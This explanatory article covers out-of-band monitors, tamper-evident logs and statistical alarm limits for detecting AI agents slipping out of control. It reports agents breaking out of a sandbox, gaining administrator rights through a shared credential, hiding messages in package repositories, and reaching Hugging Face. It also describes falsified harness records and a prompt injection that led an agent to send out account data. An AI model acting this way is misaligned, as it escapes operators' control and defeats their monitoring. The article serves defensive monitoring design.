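# Independent monitors and baseline alarms for detecting loss of control over AI agents

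## What is an out-of-band monitor, and what is it meant to detect?

An out-of-band monitor tracks an AI agent, and sends alarms about it, through channels the agent does not use, write to or control. It can raise an alarm when the agent's behaviour departs from a baseline, a statistical description of how the agent normally behaves. Its purpose is to detect that an agent is slipping out of its operators' control while they can still intervene.

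### Agents and loss of control

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code, calling tools or visiting websites, with little step-by-step instruction. A person decides whether to act on a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may act on its own mistake, for example by sending a wrong payment, before anyone reviews it.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists three factors that determine how much monitoring an agent needs: the stakes of its actions, how easily someone can reverse them, and what the agent's design lets it do, such as keep a memory between sessions or pick its own tools. Money transfers, deleted records and sent messages count as irreversible, so an alarm that arrives after one of them cannot undo it. Early detection is therefore most useful when harm builds up over many actions, because an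 alarm after the first few can still prevent the rest.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has moved so far outside its authorised limits that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what follows. (The report called this state hypothetical in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation.) An agent that deletes a file it had no permission to touch has gone outside its limits, but its operator has not lost control if they can stop it and restore the file from a copy.

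Other definitions of loss of control set different thresholds, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) compares several. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models describes the risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The paper itself uses a method of accident analysis from safety-critical industries, in which a system has already escaped control once it operates outside its safety constraints, so the unauthorised deletion would count.

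The disagreement matters here because no alarm measures loss of control directly; a monitor records only what an agent does. Whether operators could still stop the agent depends as much on the operators and their tools as on the agent, and counting network connections does not reveal it. Of the seven warning signs that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list, unauthorised resource acquisition is the easiest to turn into things a machine can count: unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permissions, anomalous calls to other software, and attempts to copy data out. Scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing to comply, is much harder to count because it is designed to look like ordinary conduct.

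Loss of control can also be partial and slow. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think it is most likely to emerge gradually. They propose a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5, with a threshold beyond which operators cannot return the system to a safe state without destructive measures. Timely intervention can still prevent escalation below that threshold, so early detection is useful to the extent that alarms arrive before the threshold is crossed.

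It is hard to say how often they would. The expectation that loss of control would develop gradually comes mainly from four closed-door discussions among specialists, and nobody has a set of completed cases to check it against. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also acknowledge that AI systems act faster than people respond, so at the higher levels there may be too little time between detection and containment. Barrett and colleagues report a wide range of views on speed, from a sudden breakout from a developer's laboratory to a loss of human influence that takes years. A monitor that totals its counts once a day would offer little protection against a sudden breakout.

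The International AI Safety Report distinguishes active loss of control, in which the AI system undermines human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. This happens on a small scale when nobody reads an alarm. A monitor pointed at the agent will not detect passive loss of control, because the agent's behaviour may not change.

### Where the words come from

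"In-band" and "out-of-band" are terms from telecommunications and network engineering. An administrator who manages a distant router over the same network that the router serves is working in-band. This is cheap and usually works well, but a wrong setting can take down the network and, with it, the connection needed to correct the setting. An out-of-band line avoids this problem by using a separate cable or a mobile connection to a dedicated port on the device. It still works when the main network has failed and, in many designs, even when the device's own operating system has failed.

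The second reason for a separate line is that the main network may be compromised. The US National Security Agency's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) describes out-of-band management as an alternate path that isolates management traffic from everyday traffic, so that an infected machine on the everyday network cannot reach the controls. In December 2024, after intruders linked to China had broken into major telephone and internet providers, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners advised network operators to build such a path, physically separate from the network that carries customers' data. CISA's *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure* also makes two recommendations that apply almost word for word to AI agents: operators should not rely on a device as the authority on its own configuration, and they should keep copies of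 logs off-site, where an intruder cannot modify or delete them.

The same distinction applies to AI agents. An in-band monitor depends on the agent's own channel. It may read the agent's reports or a log file the agent can write to, or it may run beside the agent with the same permissions. Sabotage by the agent or an ordinary crash can therefore make the monitor's evidence unreliable. An out-of-band monitor uses records that the agent neither produces nor can alter. The alarm needs the same protection as the data, because an agent that manages the mailbox used for warnings could stop them from reaching anyone.

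NSA distinguishes two degrees of separation. Physical segmentation gives management traffic its own cables, switches and workstations, while virtual segmentation uses software to keep that traffic apart on shared physical links. Virtual segmentation costs less but protects less. NSA also notes that designers who separate the traffic often overlook a shared login server or logging service, which then connects the two networks. An agent's operators can make the same mistake by storing the monitor's records on a server that accepts the agent's credentials. These documents concern human intruders in communications networks, so they support the design only by analogy and contain no evidence on how well it works for AI agents.

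### An invented example

In an invented example, a firm uses an agent to collect prices from suppliers' websites. A gateway that the agent cannot alter sits at the edge of the firm's network and counts how many outside domains (named internet addresses, such as a supplier's site) the agent contacts each day. For two months the count is about 12 a day, never below 7 or above 18, and then one Tuesday it rises to 140.

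The two months of counts supply the baseline. The firm has to assume that the agent did not misbehave during that time, since nothing in the counts proves it. The baseline is fixed if the firm keeps using those two months indefinitely, and rolling if the firm recalculates it every night from the latest sixty days.

The monitor raises an alarm when a count passes the alarm limit. Engineers normally calculate this limit from the spread of past counts; in this example it is 25. Tuesday's count of 140 is far beyond it, so the alarm goes off, but it doesn't show why the count was so high. A manager may have added a hundred suppliers to the agent's list that morning, in which case it is a false alarm. The agent may have got stuck following advertising links, which is a fault but hardly a loss of control. Or it may be probing computers that have nothing to do with prices.

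On Wednesday the agent copies the firm's customer list to a single unfamiliar domain. The day's count is 13, well within the usual range, so no alarm sounds, which is a missed detection. A monitor that measured the volume of outgoing data might have caught it, so choosing what to measure matters at least as much as choosing the limit.

Detection delay is the time from the start of a change in behaviour to the alarm. If Tuesday's burst began at 9 a.m. and the gateway totals its counts at midnight, the delay is fifteen hours. Slow changes take longer to detect. An agent that starts from 12 domains and adds two a day will contact 14 on the first day and 16 on the second, and it will not pass the limit of 25 until the seventh. The firm could lower the limit to 15 and get its alarm on the second day, but then every ordinary day with 16, 17 or 18 domains would also set off an alarm.

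Statisticians measure this trade-off by the average run length, which is the average number of observations before an alarm. It should be long while behaviour is normal and short once behaviour has changed, but moving the alarm limit either lengthens both or shortens both. Partnership on AI says that poorly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm the people who receive the alarms or miss critical failures.

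### Permitted, harmful or unusual

The firm could have judged those 140 domains in other ways. The simplest is to list the domains the agent may contact and block, or at least report, every other one. CISA recommends the equivalent for networks, which is to deny all traffic except what the operator has expressly allowed and log the traffic denied. Such a rule needs no history, so it works from the first minute. However, it covers only what somebody thought to include, and an agent cannot do open-ended research from a short list.

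Another way is to have a reviewer, either a person or a second AI model, read what the agent did and decide whether it is harmful. The reviewer may also read the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic, recommends searching this text for intent to misbehave, alongside other safety methods. The paper calls the method promising but imperfect, since it misses some misbehaviour. It also warns that the method may be fragile. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) shares this worry, since technical and commercial pressures on AI development could end the opportunity to use it. Because the agent produces the text, a monitor that depends on it is also in-band, however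 well the operators protect the machine on which the reviewer runs.

With a baseline alarm, the monitor compares the agent's current behavior with its past behavior and flags anything unusual. It can therefore flag misbehavior that nobody foresaw or understands. This is the main advantage of the approach, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect future loss of control to happen partly in ways that no one has thought of.

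But unusual activity is not always harmful. The manager's hundred new suppliers, for example, make for a very unusual day but cause no harm. A baseline monitor can also miss harm that is routine, which is worse. If an agent has sent customer data to the wrong address every day since the reference period began, the leak is part of its baseline, and the monitor would raise an alarm only if the leak stopped. When a baseline alarm does go off, somebody still has to apply a rule or review the content to find out what happened.

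How a monitor evaluates activity is separate from where it gets its data. If the firm's gateway checked each domain against an approved list, it would be an out-of-band monitor without a baseline. A program inside the agent's environment that calculated a baseline from logs the agent writes would still be in-band. CISA advises network operators to use access rules and a baseline of normal behaviour together. Partnership on AI also argues for layers of controls, saying that no single control catches every failure.

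### From factory charts to user profiles

The statistical idea dates to May 1924, when Walter Shewhart, who worked on quality control for the Bell telephone companies, sent his supervisor a memorandum containing the first control chart. A control chart plots a quantity over time against limits calculated from past data. Factories tended to adjust their machines after each run of bad parts, and the adjustments added to the variation. Shewhart separated chance causes, which produce the ordinary scatter of any process, from assignable causes, which someone can find and remove. Factory staff were to look for an assignable cause only when a point fell outside the limits.

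He set the limits wide, based on practical experience. Too many false alarms stopped production, led to wasted searches, and would eventually make operators ignore the chart.

In a memorandum reprinted in Hunter's *The First Control Chart*, Shewhart wrote that his form would indicate whether changes in the percentage of defective apparatus were significant, "that is, to indicate whether or not the product is satisfactory." In a telephone factory, it is reasonable to treat a significant increase in defects as a sign of an unsatisfactory product, because a higher share of defects is bad in itself. The same inference doesn't hold for an AI agent when the measure is the number of domains, because an increase in that number is not bad in itself.

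Dorothy Denning brought the approach to computer security in 1987. Her intrusion-detection model is based on the hypothesis that someone who breaks into a computer, or misuses legitimate access to it, will use it abnormally, and that this will show in the audit records, which log who did what and when. The model keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour. When a new audit record arrives, the system compares it with the relevant profile, updates the profile if necessary, and reports an anomaly if the record does not fit the profile. Separate rules cover known kinds of misuse. Because the profiles describe normal use, the model does not depend on any particular computer, weakness or type of attack.

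Early intrusion-detection systems already did much of what an out-of-band monitor does with an AI agent. The operating system wrote the audit records, so an ordinary user could not edit them, although an intruder with administrator powers perhaps could. The profile of normal behaviour was a rolling baseline. NIDES, a later system from the research institute SRI, also learned adaptively what was normal for individual users, groups and remote computers, and flagged behaviour that deviated significantly from it.

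Adaptive learning is useful because an employee who moves to a new job eventually stops setting off alarms, but the profile can also come to include misuse that grows slowly enough. Both effects are stronger with AI agents. Their behaviour can drift, or change gradually, for harmless or harmful reasons, and a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight while the agent keeps its name and login. An agent may even change in ways that make alarms rarer without making misbehaviour rarer, which an employee's transfer to another department would not do.

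## What can a monitor see without relying on the agent?

Suppose the price-collecting agent in the invented example fetches one supplier's price list. The model produces text that names a tool and a web address. The harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, passes the call to a gateway. The operating system starts a program and opens a connection, a credential service issues any permission the call needs, and the request leaves through the firm's network exit for the supplier's server. The cloud provider charges for the computing time. Each of these steps can produce a record of the request.

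| Observation point | What it can record | Who could alter the record |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's transcript | The model's text, its tool calls and their results | The harness, and the agent if it can write to the file |
| Tool gateway | Each call, its arguments and the gateway's decision | The gateway's administrators |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, connections made | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine |
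| Credential service | Each permission, its holder, its scope and its time | The service's administrators |
| Network exit | Destination, time and volume of traffic | The network's administrators |
| Supplier's server | The request as it arrived | The supplier |
| Cloud bill | Quantities of computing, model use and traffic | The cloud provider |

An agent that gets hold of an administrator's credentials has the administrator's power over the record.

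### From the model's output to the outside server

The transcript contains the most detail, but it is weak evidence. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running agents and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in every one. Records can also lose content without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. SWE-agent dropped replies in 19 of its 28 runs with one vendor's model. The records looked complete, and the study found the gaps only because it kept a second record outside the harness.

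A tool gateway's log does not depend on the harness's account. The log needs to include the arguments of each call, since "fetched a page" could describe a price list or a page of stolen passwords. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out that a September 2026 draft from the IETF, an internet standards body, omits arguments from its minimum audit fields. The gateway records only the calls that pass through it, so an agent that can run operating system commands may fetch the page without the gateway recording it.

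The operating system can record such a command. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attaches small probes to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and follows every program the agent starts and any programs those start. The probes slowed the agent by 2.9% on average across three coding tasks. *AgentSight* describes the boundaries it observes as tamper-proof, but that holds only while the agent lacks administrator rights over the machine. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, two agents separately gained such rights over the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted software). After that, nobody could safely rely on a log stored only on that machine.

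A monitor can check the credential service's records to tell whether permission was granted or only claimed. In a teaching case with made-up records by Zhao and colleagues, a firm's policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window for one email, but the credential service holds no matching permission, so the email broke the policy. The service can identify an agent only if it gives each agent its own credential. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for an internal service that supplied software packages, so that service's login records alone could not be used to separate one agent's requests from another's.

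In the invented example, the count of domains comes from the network exit. The exit usually cannot record the content of requests, because encryption hides it. Its count is complete only if there is no other way out. Dai and colleagues confined 84 test runs to a network whose single exit was a logging proxy, a relay that copies what passes through it, and no attempt to connect by another route succeeded. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the package service, so an exit log would list that service as the source of the traffic. A monitor that counts destinations for each agent therefore has to cover every service that can make requests on the agent's behalf.

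Neither the agent nor the firm can access the supplier's own log, unless the agent breaks into the server. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes an account of investigators using such logs. They rebuilt the agent's actions from its logs on a code sandbox and matched them with Hugging Face's platform logs. These logs are more useful for investigation than for early warning, because a firm cannot normally read its suppliers' logs. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, also note that several parties hold data about an agent's actions and do not share it.

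The cloud bill is about as hard to alter and much easier for the firm to obtain. It lists only quantities and is often hours late, but an agent that runs extra copies of itself on the firm's account has to use computing time, which appears on the bill. The Australian Government's standard for agentic AI suggests alerts for high processor use and high use of tokens, the units of text in which providers measure model use.

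### A three-entry hash chain

Tamper-evident logging makes later changes to a record visible. It uses a hash function H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint h(i) depends on the entry's content x(i) and the previous entry's fingerprint: h(i) = H(h(i−1), x(i)).

Suppose the firm's gateway logs its counts for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. A toy hash function multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the day's count, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from an agreed value of 7.

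| Day | Count | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 12 | 31 × 7 + 12 = 229 | 229 |
| Tuesday | 140 | 31 × 229 + 140 = 7,239 | 239 |
| Wednesday | 13 | 31 × 239 + 13 = 7,422 | 422 |

An intruder now changes Tuesday's 140 to 14. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets 7,113, so the fingerprint is 113 instead of the stored 239. If the intruder replaces 239 with 113, the mismatch moves to Wednesday, where the calculation gives 516 instead of the stored 422. If the intruder then replaces 422 with 516, the whole chain is consistent, and only someone who kept a copy of 422 out of the intruder's reach can tell that the history has changed. The same copy would reveal the deletion of Wednesday's entry, which otherwise leaves a shorter but consistent chain.

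The toy function is easy to defeat, since a count of 1,140 gives the same fingerprint as 140. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, proves that with such functions, changing one entry alters every later fingerprint with overwhelming probability, so a verifier who holds the latest one can check the whole history. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a permission service that runs on a separate machine from the agent, lets operators store the latest fingerprint in an outside medium for this purpose. Without that copy, an administrator could rewrite the entire table undetected.

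Methods for detecting changes to records are older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces them to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, and then to Schneier and Kelsey, who protected the log entries a machine writes before an intruder takes it over, but not those it writes afterwards. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) chain together records of an agent's actions and regularly copy a fingerprint to a public blockchain, a ledger that no single party can rewrite. Their prototype adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and in tests on synthetic workloads it detected every edit, deletion and reordering. But they cannot guarantee that what the machine writes is true once an intruder controls it. They also don't aim for a complete record, since the recorder protects only the events that reach it.

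### Unaltered is not the same as complete

Later in the same teaching case, the agent's log has a valid signature and an intact hash chain. It lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway delivered four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent's log alone cannot establish whether every email complied, even if the log is signed. An agent might send three permitted emails, or it might also send a forbidden one and leave it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule based only on the log must give the same verdict, and "every email complied" would be false in the second case. A violation is easier to prove, because one email in the gateway's record is enough if the credential service's log is complete and contains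 no permission for it.

Dai and colleagues tested the same point by experiment. They added a hash chain to a harness and made the harness falsify its record in 28 runs, leaving out the model's reply in half of them and inserting a sentence the model never produced in the other half. The chain still verified in all 28. They then compared each record with a ledger kept outside the harness, which covered the harness's traffic with the model and its actions on the machine. This comparison exposed all 28 falsehoods, because the omitted replies appeared only in the ledger and the invented sentences appeared only in the record.

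A stricter test used another vendor's model, with every rule fixed before the runs began. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations. On the 84 unaltered records, the check for inventions raised no false alarms. The check for omissions flagged 15, all because SWE-agent had actually dropped calls.

The ledger needs to record both model traffic and machine activity. In a further experiment, the harness changed a failed test into a pass before the model saw the result, so the record of model traffic contained the false result too. The record of machine activity included the test program's exit code, a number that signals success or failure, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. The tasks took at most seven minutes, and the harness did the tampering rather than the agent, so the detection rates may not carry over to an agent that misbehaves during months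 of deployment. The reason for keeping a second record still applies in that case.

### What independence requires

A monitor needs its own credentials, which the agent cannot use or obtain. In the *aiAuthZ* design, the software that runs the agent holds no keys and no policy, so someone who takes over that software cannot change the policy. Sharing credentials is dangerous. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents used their shared credential for the package service to gain administrator rights over it.

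Data should flow from the observation point to the monitor and never back, so that the agent cannot connect to the monitor. A one-way path still carries text that the agent chose, such as file names and web addresses. If the monitor uses an AI model to read that text, the model may be influenced by it. A monitor that only counts requests is much less exposed.

The records belong in append-only storage, which allows new entries but not edits or deletions. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider such storage, combined with a hash chain, sufficient for a firm's internal audits. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that if the people who run the agents also run the log, outsiders still have to trust them.

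This is a reason to have a separate operator run the monitor. The proofs by Zhao and colleagues assume that the gateway and the credential service are run by teams that the agent's team does not control. Nagaraj points out that a company that must halt a model for review whenever it reports a significant change has an incentive not to report one, which is a reason to look outside the company as well. The model provider's records can serve as an outside check. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their ledger byte for byte. This check is not independent when a developer runs agents on its own model, as OpenAI did, because the provider and the operator are the same company.

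Alarms need a route that the agent can neither block nor read. The route can also fail by accident, so engineers often have a monitor send a regular signal while all is well and treat a missing signal as an alarm.

Finally, operators must be able to stop the agent without its cooperation, for example by revoking its credentials and closing its network exit. Ending the agent's own process may not be enough because, as Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation*, the agent may already have delegated work, scheduled a task or started a program that keeps running. Lu's shutdown controller works from protected records of everything each agent has started, and an independent verifier then checks for remaining programs and permissions. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of programs that its models had created, removed 22 administrator accounts, and disabled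 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages.

### Silent monitoring

Lu combines several of these conditions in a pattern called silent monitoring, intended for pre-release tests of AI agents, where evaluators sometimes relax safeguards to find out what an agent would do without them. The agent works in a sandbox, and the monitor sits outside the sandbox but inside an outer boundary that stays closed.

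The monitor receives records of actions, tool calls and network activity through a one-way channel. It does not question the agent or change the agent's inputs or rewards. It sends its findings to human evaluators by a separate route, where the agent cannot read them. Lu withholds the findings because an agent that receives them may realise it is being monitored, and may then change its behaviour or hide what it can do. Because the monitor does not affect rewards, its alarms also stay out of the agent's training.

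Evaluators don't always have to stop a test after an alert. If an agent escapes the sandbox but remains within the outer boundary, they may continue the test to see whether the agent recruits another. They must stop if the test could affect real systems or people, if the agent exceeds agreed limits, or if they can no longer monitor it adequately.

Lu notes that recording more detail and flagging more uncertain events takes more computing power, storage and reviewers' time. The monitor's findings never return to the agent, so they do not correct its behaviour, and other controls have to stop it when necessary. Lu also notes that the agent may still work out that it is being observed. Lu proposes an architecture but reports no experiment, so it is unknown how far the monitor's silence preserves an agent's natural behaviour.

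The one-way channel would also suit deployed agents, but Lu recommends that operators of deployed systems block or contain unsafe activity rather than let it continue.

### The comparison with plant safety systems

Chemical plants and refineries have long followed a similar rule. IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems in the process industries, calls for a plant's safety system to be separate enough from its ordinary control system that a fault in the control system does not compromise the safety system. In a typical design, the control system keeps the liquid in a tank at the right level, and a safety system with its own sensor, controller and valve shuts off the supply if the level rises too high.

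Keeping a safety system separate from the control system lets engineers multiply their failure probabilities. If a tank's control system fails once in ten years and its safety system fails to respond one time in a hundred, the tank should overflow about once in a thousand years. This works because the liquid does not adapt to get past the valve, but an agent may. Lu describes how an agent that fails at a task can plan again, try other tools and find an unexpected route to its goal, so whatever got it past one barrier may help it past the next. In that case the two failures are not independent, and multiplying their probabilities understates the risk.

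The plant also has a measurable danger and a known safe state, since a level sensor shows how close a tank is to overflowing and closing a valve stops the flow. But for AI agents, no single number measures loss of control, and stopping an agent can leave work running elsewhere.

The comparison is strongest for narrow limits. As Lu notes, a network rule can block access to the public internet without information about the agent's task, much as a level switch works without information about the chemistry.

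### Monitors that are only partly independent

Many monitors read the agent's own account, and Dai and colleagues measured how well AI models and people do this. Given the harness's record, three AI models named the fault that the agent had been working on in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. They were much worse at noticing when the record had been altered. The model that was best at naming faults recognised 49% of altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of unaltered ones. Another recognised 85% but wrongly suspected 42%. A majority vote of human readers caught 37% of altered records. A monitor that reads transcripts may therefore diagnose honest failures well and still miss about half of false records.

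A monitor that shares infrastructure with the agent may work for months and then fail during the intrusion it was built to detect. On July 19, OpenAI's agents gained access to tokens for the cloud services that manage its secrets and identities. Any monitor that logged in through those services could no longer count as independent, even if it ran on a separate machine.

Some monitors use a model from the same family as the agent, so the two may share blind spots. There is little direct evidence on this. One of the three readers in *Hearsay* named the fault in 91% of runs where the agents used the same model as it did, and in 83% and 88% of runs that used two other vendors' models. Familiarity may therefore help a little with understanding, but the experiment did not test whether a model would overlook misbehaviour by a copy of itself. Using a different model does not remove the whole problem.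 Lu warns that different supervisors may rely on the same incorrect information, so their agreement does not establish that an action is safe.

### Distance and purpose

The records furthest from the agent are the hardest to alter, but they reveal the least about why it acted. The firm's exit log can show that the agent contacted 140 domains, but not that a manager had asked it to. Zheng and colleagues call this a semantic gap. They write that an agent writing a data-analysis script looks the same at the operating-system level as a compromised agent writing a malicious program.

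AgentSight, a monitoring program, collects evidence of both an agent's purpose and its actions. It intercepts the traffic between agent and model after decryption, and links it to activity on the machine by timing, by matching names and addresses, and by tracking which program started which. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to read a file of user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and a second AI model judged the actions inconsistent with the agent's task. This is a single case, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate. The evidence of purpose is also still text that went into or came out of the agent's model, so although intercepting it prevents the harness from changing it later, the model's stated reasons may still be false.

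More evidence does not necessarily improve judgement. When Dai and colleagues gave their AI readers the outside ledger along with the harness's record, the share of faults they named in the main set of runs changed by at most two percentage points. The ledger helped when software compared it with the record line by line.

It therefore makes sense to base alarms on records kept farther from the agent and to use closer records to explain them. A baseline alarm needs reliable counts, which the network exit and the cloud bill can supply. When it goes off, a reviewer can check the gateway's log and then the transcript, and should treat any conflict between them as a finding. OpenAI's plans after the July incident also combine infrastructure alerts with chain-of-thought monitoring. This approach will still miss some changes, since Nagaraj proves that telemetry of limited precision cannot detect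 arbitrarily small changes in a model that keeps learning.

Counts also cost less to collect than complete logs. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank could not practically log every model call, reasoning step and tool use of its agents, and they note that network engineers may record only one packet of data in a thousand. This kind of sampling still shows a large rise in traffic but can easily miss one small transfer, such as the customer list that the invented firm's agent copied to a single domain. The firm also cannot use a sample to show that something never happened, so it still needs complete records of payments, deletions and other irreversible actions.

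## How are alarm limits calculated from recent history?

To calculate an alarm limit, an operator chooses a quantity to count, uses recent history to estimate how much it varies when the agent behaves normally, and decides how far it may move before an alarm goes off. Statisticians worked out good formulas for the last step decades ago, but these assume independent readings from a stable, bell-shaped distribution. An AI agent's readings often violate those assumptions.

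### Choosing what to count

In *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, AWS (Amazon's cloud business) advises operators to choose different measures for different types of agent, because shared limits produce either false alarms or missed detections. It suggests counting outgoing emails and retrievals across customers' records for a customer-support agent, and counting code submissions and commands for a coding agent. AWS is a vendor and gives no data to support this advice, but the reasoning is sound. The quantities below apply to most agents, and an operator can get them all from records that the agent does not write.

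| Quantity | Record that supplies it | What a rise may reveal | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | Tool gateway | A loop, or activity outside the task | More work |
| Destinations not contacted before | Network exit | Probing of outside computers | New suppliers |
| Refused permissions followed by another attempt | Credential service and gateway | Attempts to get round a restriction | A permission that someone set wrongly |
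| Changes in privileges | Credential service | An agent gaining new powers | An approved new duty |
| Messages between agents | Messaging service | Coordination that nobody assigned | A larger shared job |
| Spending | Cloud bill and payment records | Extra copies of the agent | A price rise |

On the Wednesday when the invented firm's agent leaked the customer list, the total of 13 domains was ordinary, but at least one of them was new, which is unusual for an agent that visits the same suppliers every day. A count of new domains would have shown this. Attempts after a refusal are also more informative than total requests, because they show what the agent does when it reaches a limit of its authority. Privilege changes are usually too rare to chart, so an operator does better to check each one against a list of approved changes. Messages are hard to count completely. OpenAI's agents exchanged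 theirs through package repositories, so a count from only an official messaging service would have missed them.

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, proposes a format for a profile of each agent. It records:

- the number of events per minute, with the mean, the standard deviation, and the 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles;
- the mix of event types, and how many different tools the agent uses;
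- the computing cost of each task;
- the times of day and days of the week when the agent works;
- how concentrated its payments are, for example by the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the recipients' shares.

An agent that pays four suppliers equally has a Herfindahl index of 0.25. If one of them starts to receive 90% of the money, the index rises to about 0.81, even if the total and the number of payments stay the same.

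AEBA is an internet-draft, a working document and not a standard. The IETF allows people to cite drafts only as work in progress, and this one, published in April 2026, expires on 17 October. It does not fix the alarm limit. Sharif gives each event a deviation score between 0 and 1, built from several weighted components, but each implementer picks the weights, so two products could both follow the draft and raise alarms at different points. In the draft, the software that runs the agent produces the events and may forward events that the agent signed itself. An operator who wants an out-of-band monitor would have to fill in the profile from a gateway or a network exit instead.

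### The Shewhart chart

Suppose a gateway counts an agent's requests every hour. The operator takes n past readings x₁ to xₙ and calculates their mean and their standard deviation, which measures how far readings typically lie from the mean:

mean = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

standard deviation = √( sum of (x − mean)² / (n − 1) )

In this example the mean is 400 requests an hour and the standard deviation, written σ (sigma), is 20. A Shewhart chart has limits at

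mean ± k × σ

With the usual k = 3, the limits are 400 − 60 = 340 and 400 + 60 = 460. The monitor raises an alarm if a new hourly reading falls outside these limits.

If readings follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve, a proportion of 0.00135 will be more than three standard deviations above the mean, and the same proportion will be more than three below it. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives the average run length, the average number of readings until a false alarm, as 1 / (2 × 0.00135) = 370.4. With hourly readings, that is a false alarm about every 15 days.

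Now the agent's true average rises by one standard deviation, to 420. The upper limit of 460 is two standard deviations above the new average, so each reading has about a 2.3% chance of exceeding it, and the alarm takes 44 hours on average to sound. According to the run-length table in *EWMACHART Statement*, a page in the manual for the statistics program SAS, setting the limits at two standard deviations (k = 2) shortens the delay to about 6 hours but causes a false alarm every 22 hours. With k = 3.5, false alarms occur about every 90 days, but the delay grows to 161 hours.

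A false alarm can come well before the 370-hour average. SigmaXL points out that the standard deviation of the run length is about as large as its mean. In this example, there is a 6% chance of a false alarm on the first day, and half of all false alarms come within 256 hours. A long average does not guarantee a quiet start, since a rule that went off in the first hour half the time and otherwise waited 739 hours would also average 370.

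These figures are based on a known mean and standard deviation, but the operator has only estimated them. With 50 independent readings, a 10% error in the standard deviation is common. If the true value is 20 and the estimate is 18, the limits are 346 and 454, and false alarms come every 144 hours instead of every 370. If the estimate is 22, they come about every 1,000 hours, and real changes take longer to detect.

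### Moving averages and cumulative sums

The Shewhart chart is slow to detect small changes because it uses only the latest reading. Averaging several readings detects them sooner. The average of four independent readings has a standard deviation of 10, so a rise to 420 is now two standard deviations, and the alarm comes after 6.3 averages, or about 25 hours. But a large jump may not be detected until the end of a four-hour block.

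An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) avoids the blocks by updating an average every hour:

E(i) = r × x(i) + (1 − r) × E(i−1), starting from E(0) = 400

The weight r lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller r gives older readings more influence. Once the chart has run for a while, its limits are

mean ± k × σ × √( r / (2 − r) )

With r = 0.25 and k = 3, the limits are 400 ± 22.7, or 377.3 and 422.7. They are narrower than Shewhart's limits because an average varies less than a single reading. If the average starts at 400, the limits should be even narrower in the first hours, beginning at 385 and 415.

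A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up departures from the mean after subtracting an allowance called the reference value. With z(i) = (x(i) − mean) / σ, the sum that detects a rise is

C(i) = max( 0, C(i−1) + z(i) − k ), starting from C(0) = 0

and the alarm goes off when C passes a threshold h. (This k is the reference value, not the multiplier in the other two charts.) A second sum, with −z(i) in place of z(i), detects a fall, and a two-sided CUSUM runs both. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the calculation is easy to do in requests: subtract 410 from each reading, add the result to the total, reset the total to zero if it turns negative, and raise an alarm above 100.

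The following invented readings come from an agent whose true average has just risen to 420.

| Hour | Requests | EWMA (limit 422.7) | CUSUM (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 431 | 407.8 | 21 |
| 2 | 398 | 405.3 | 9 |
| 3 | 442 | 414.5 | 41 |
| 4 | 415 | 414.6 | 46 |
| 5 | 436 | 420.0 | 72 |
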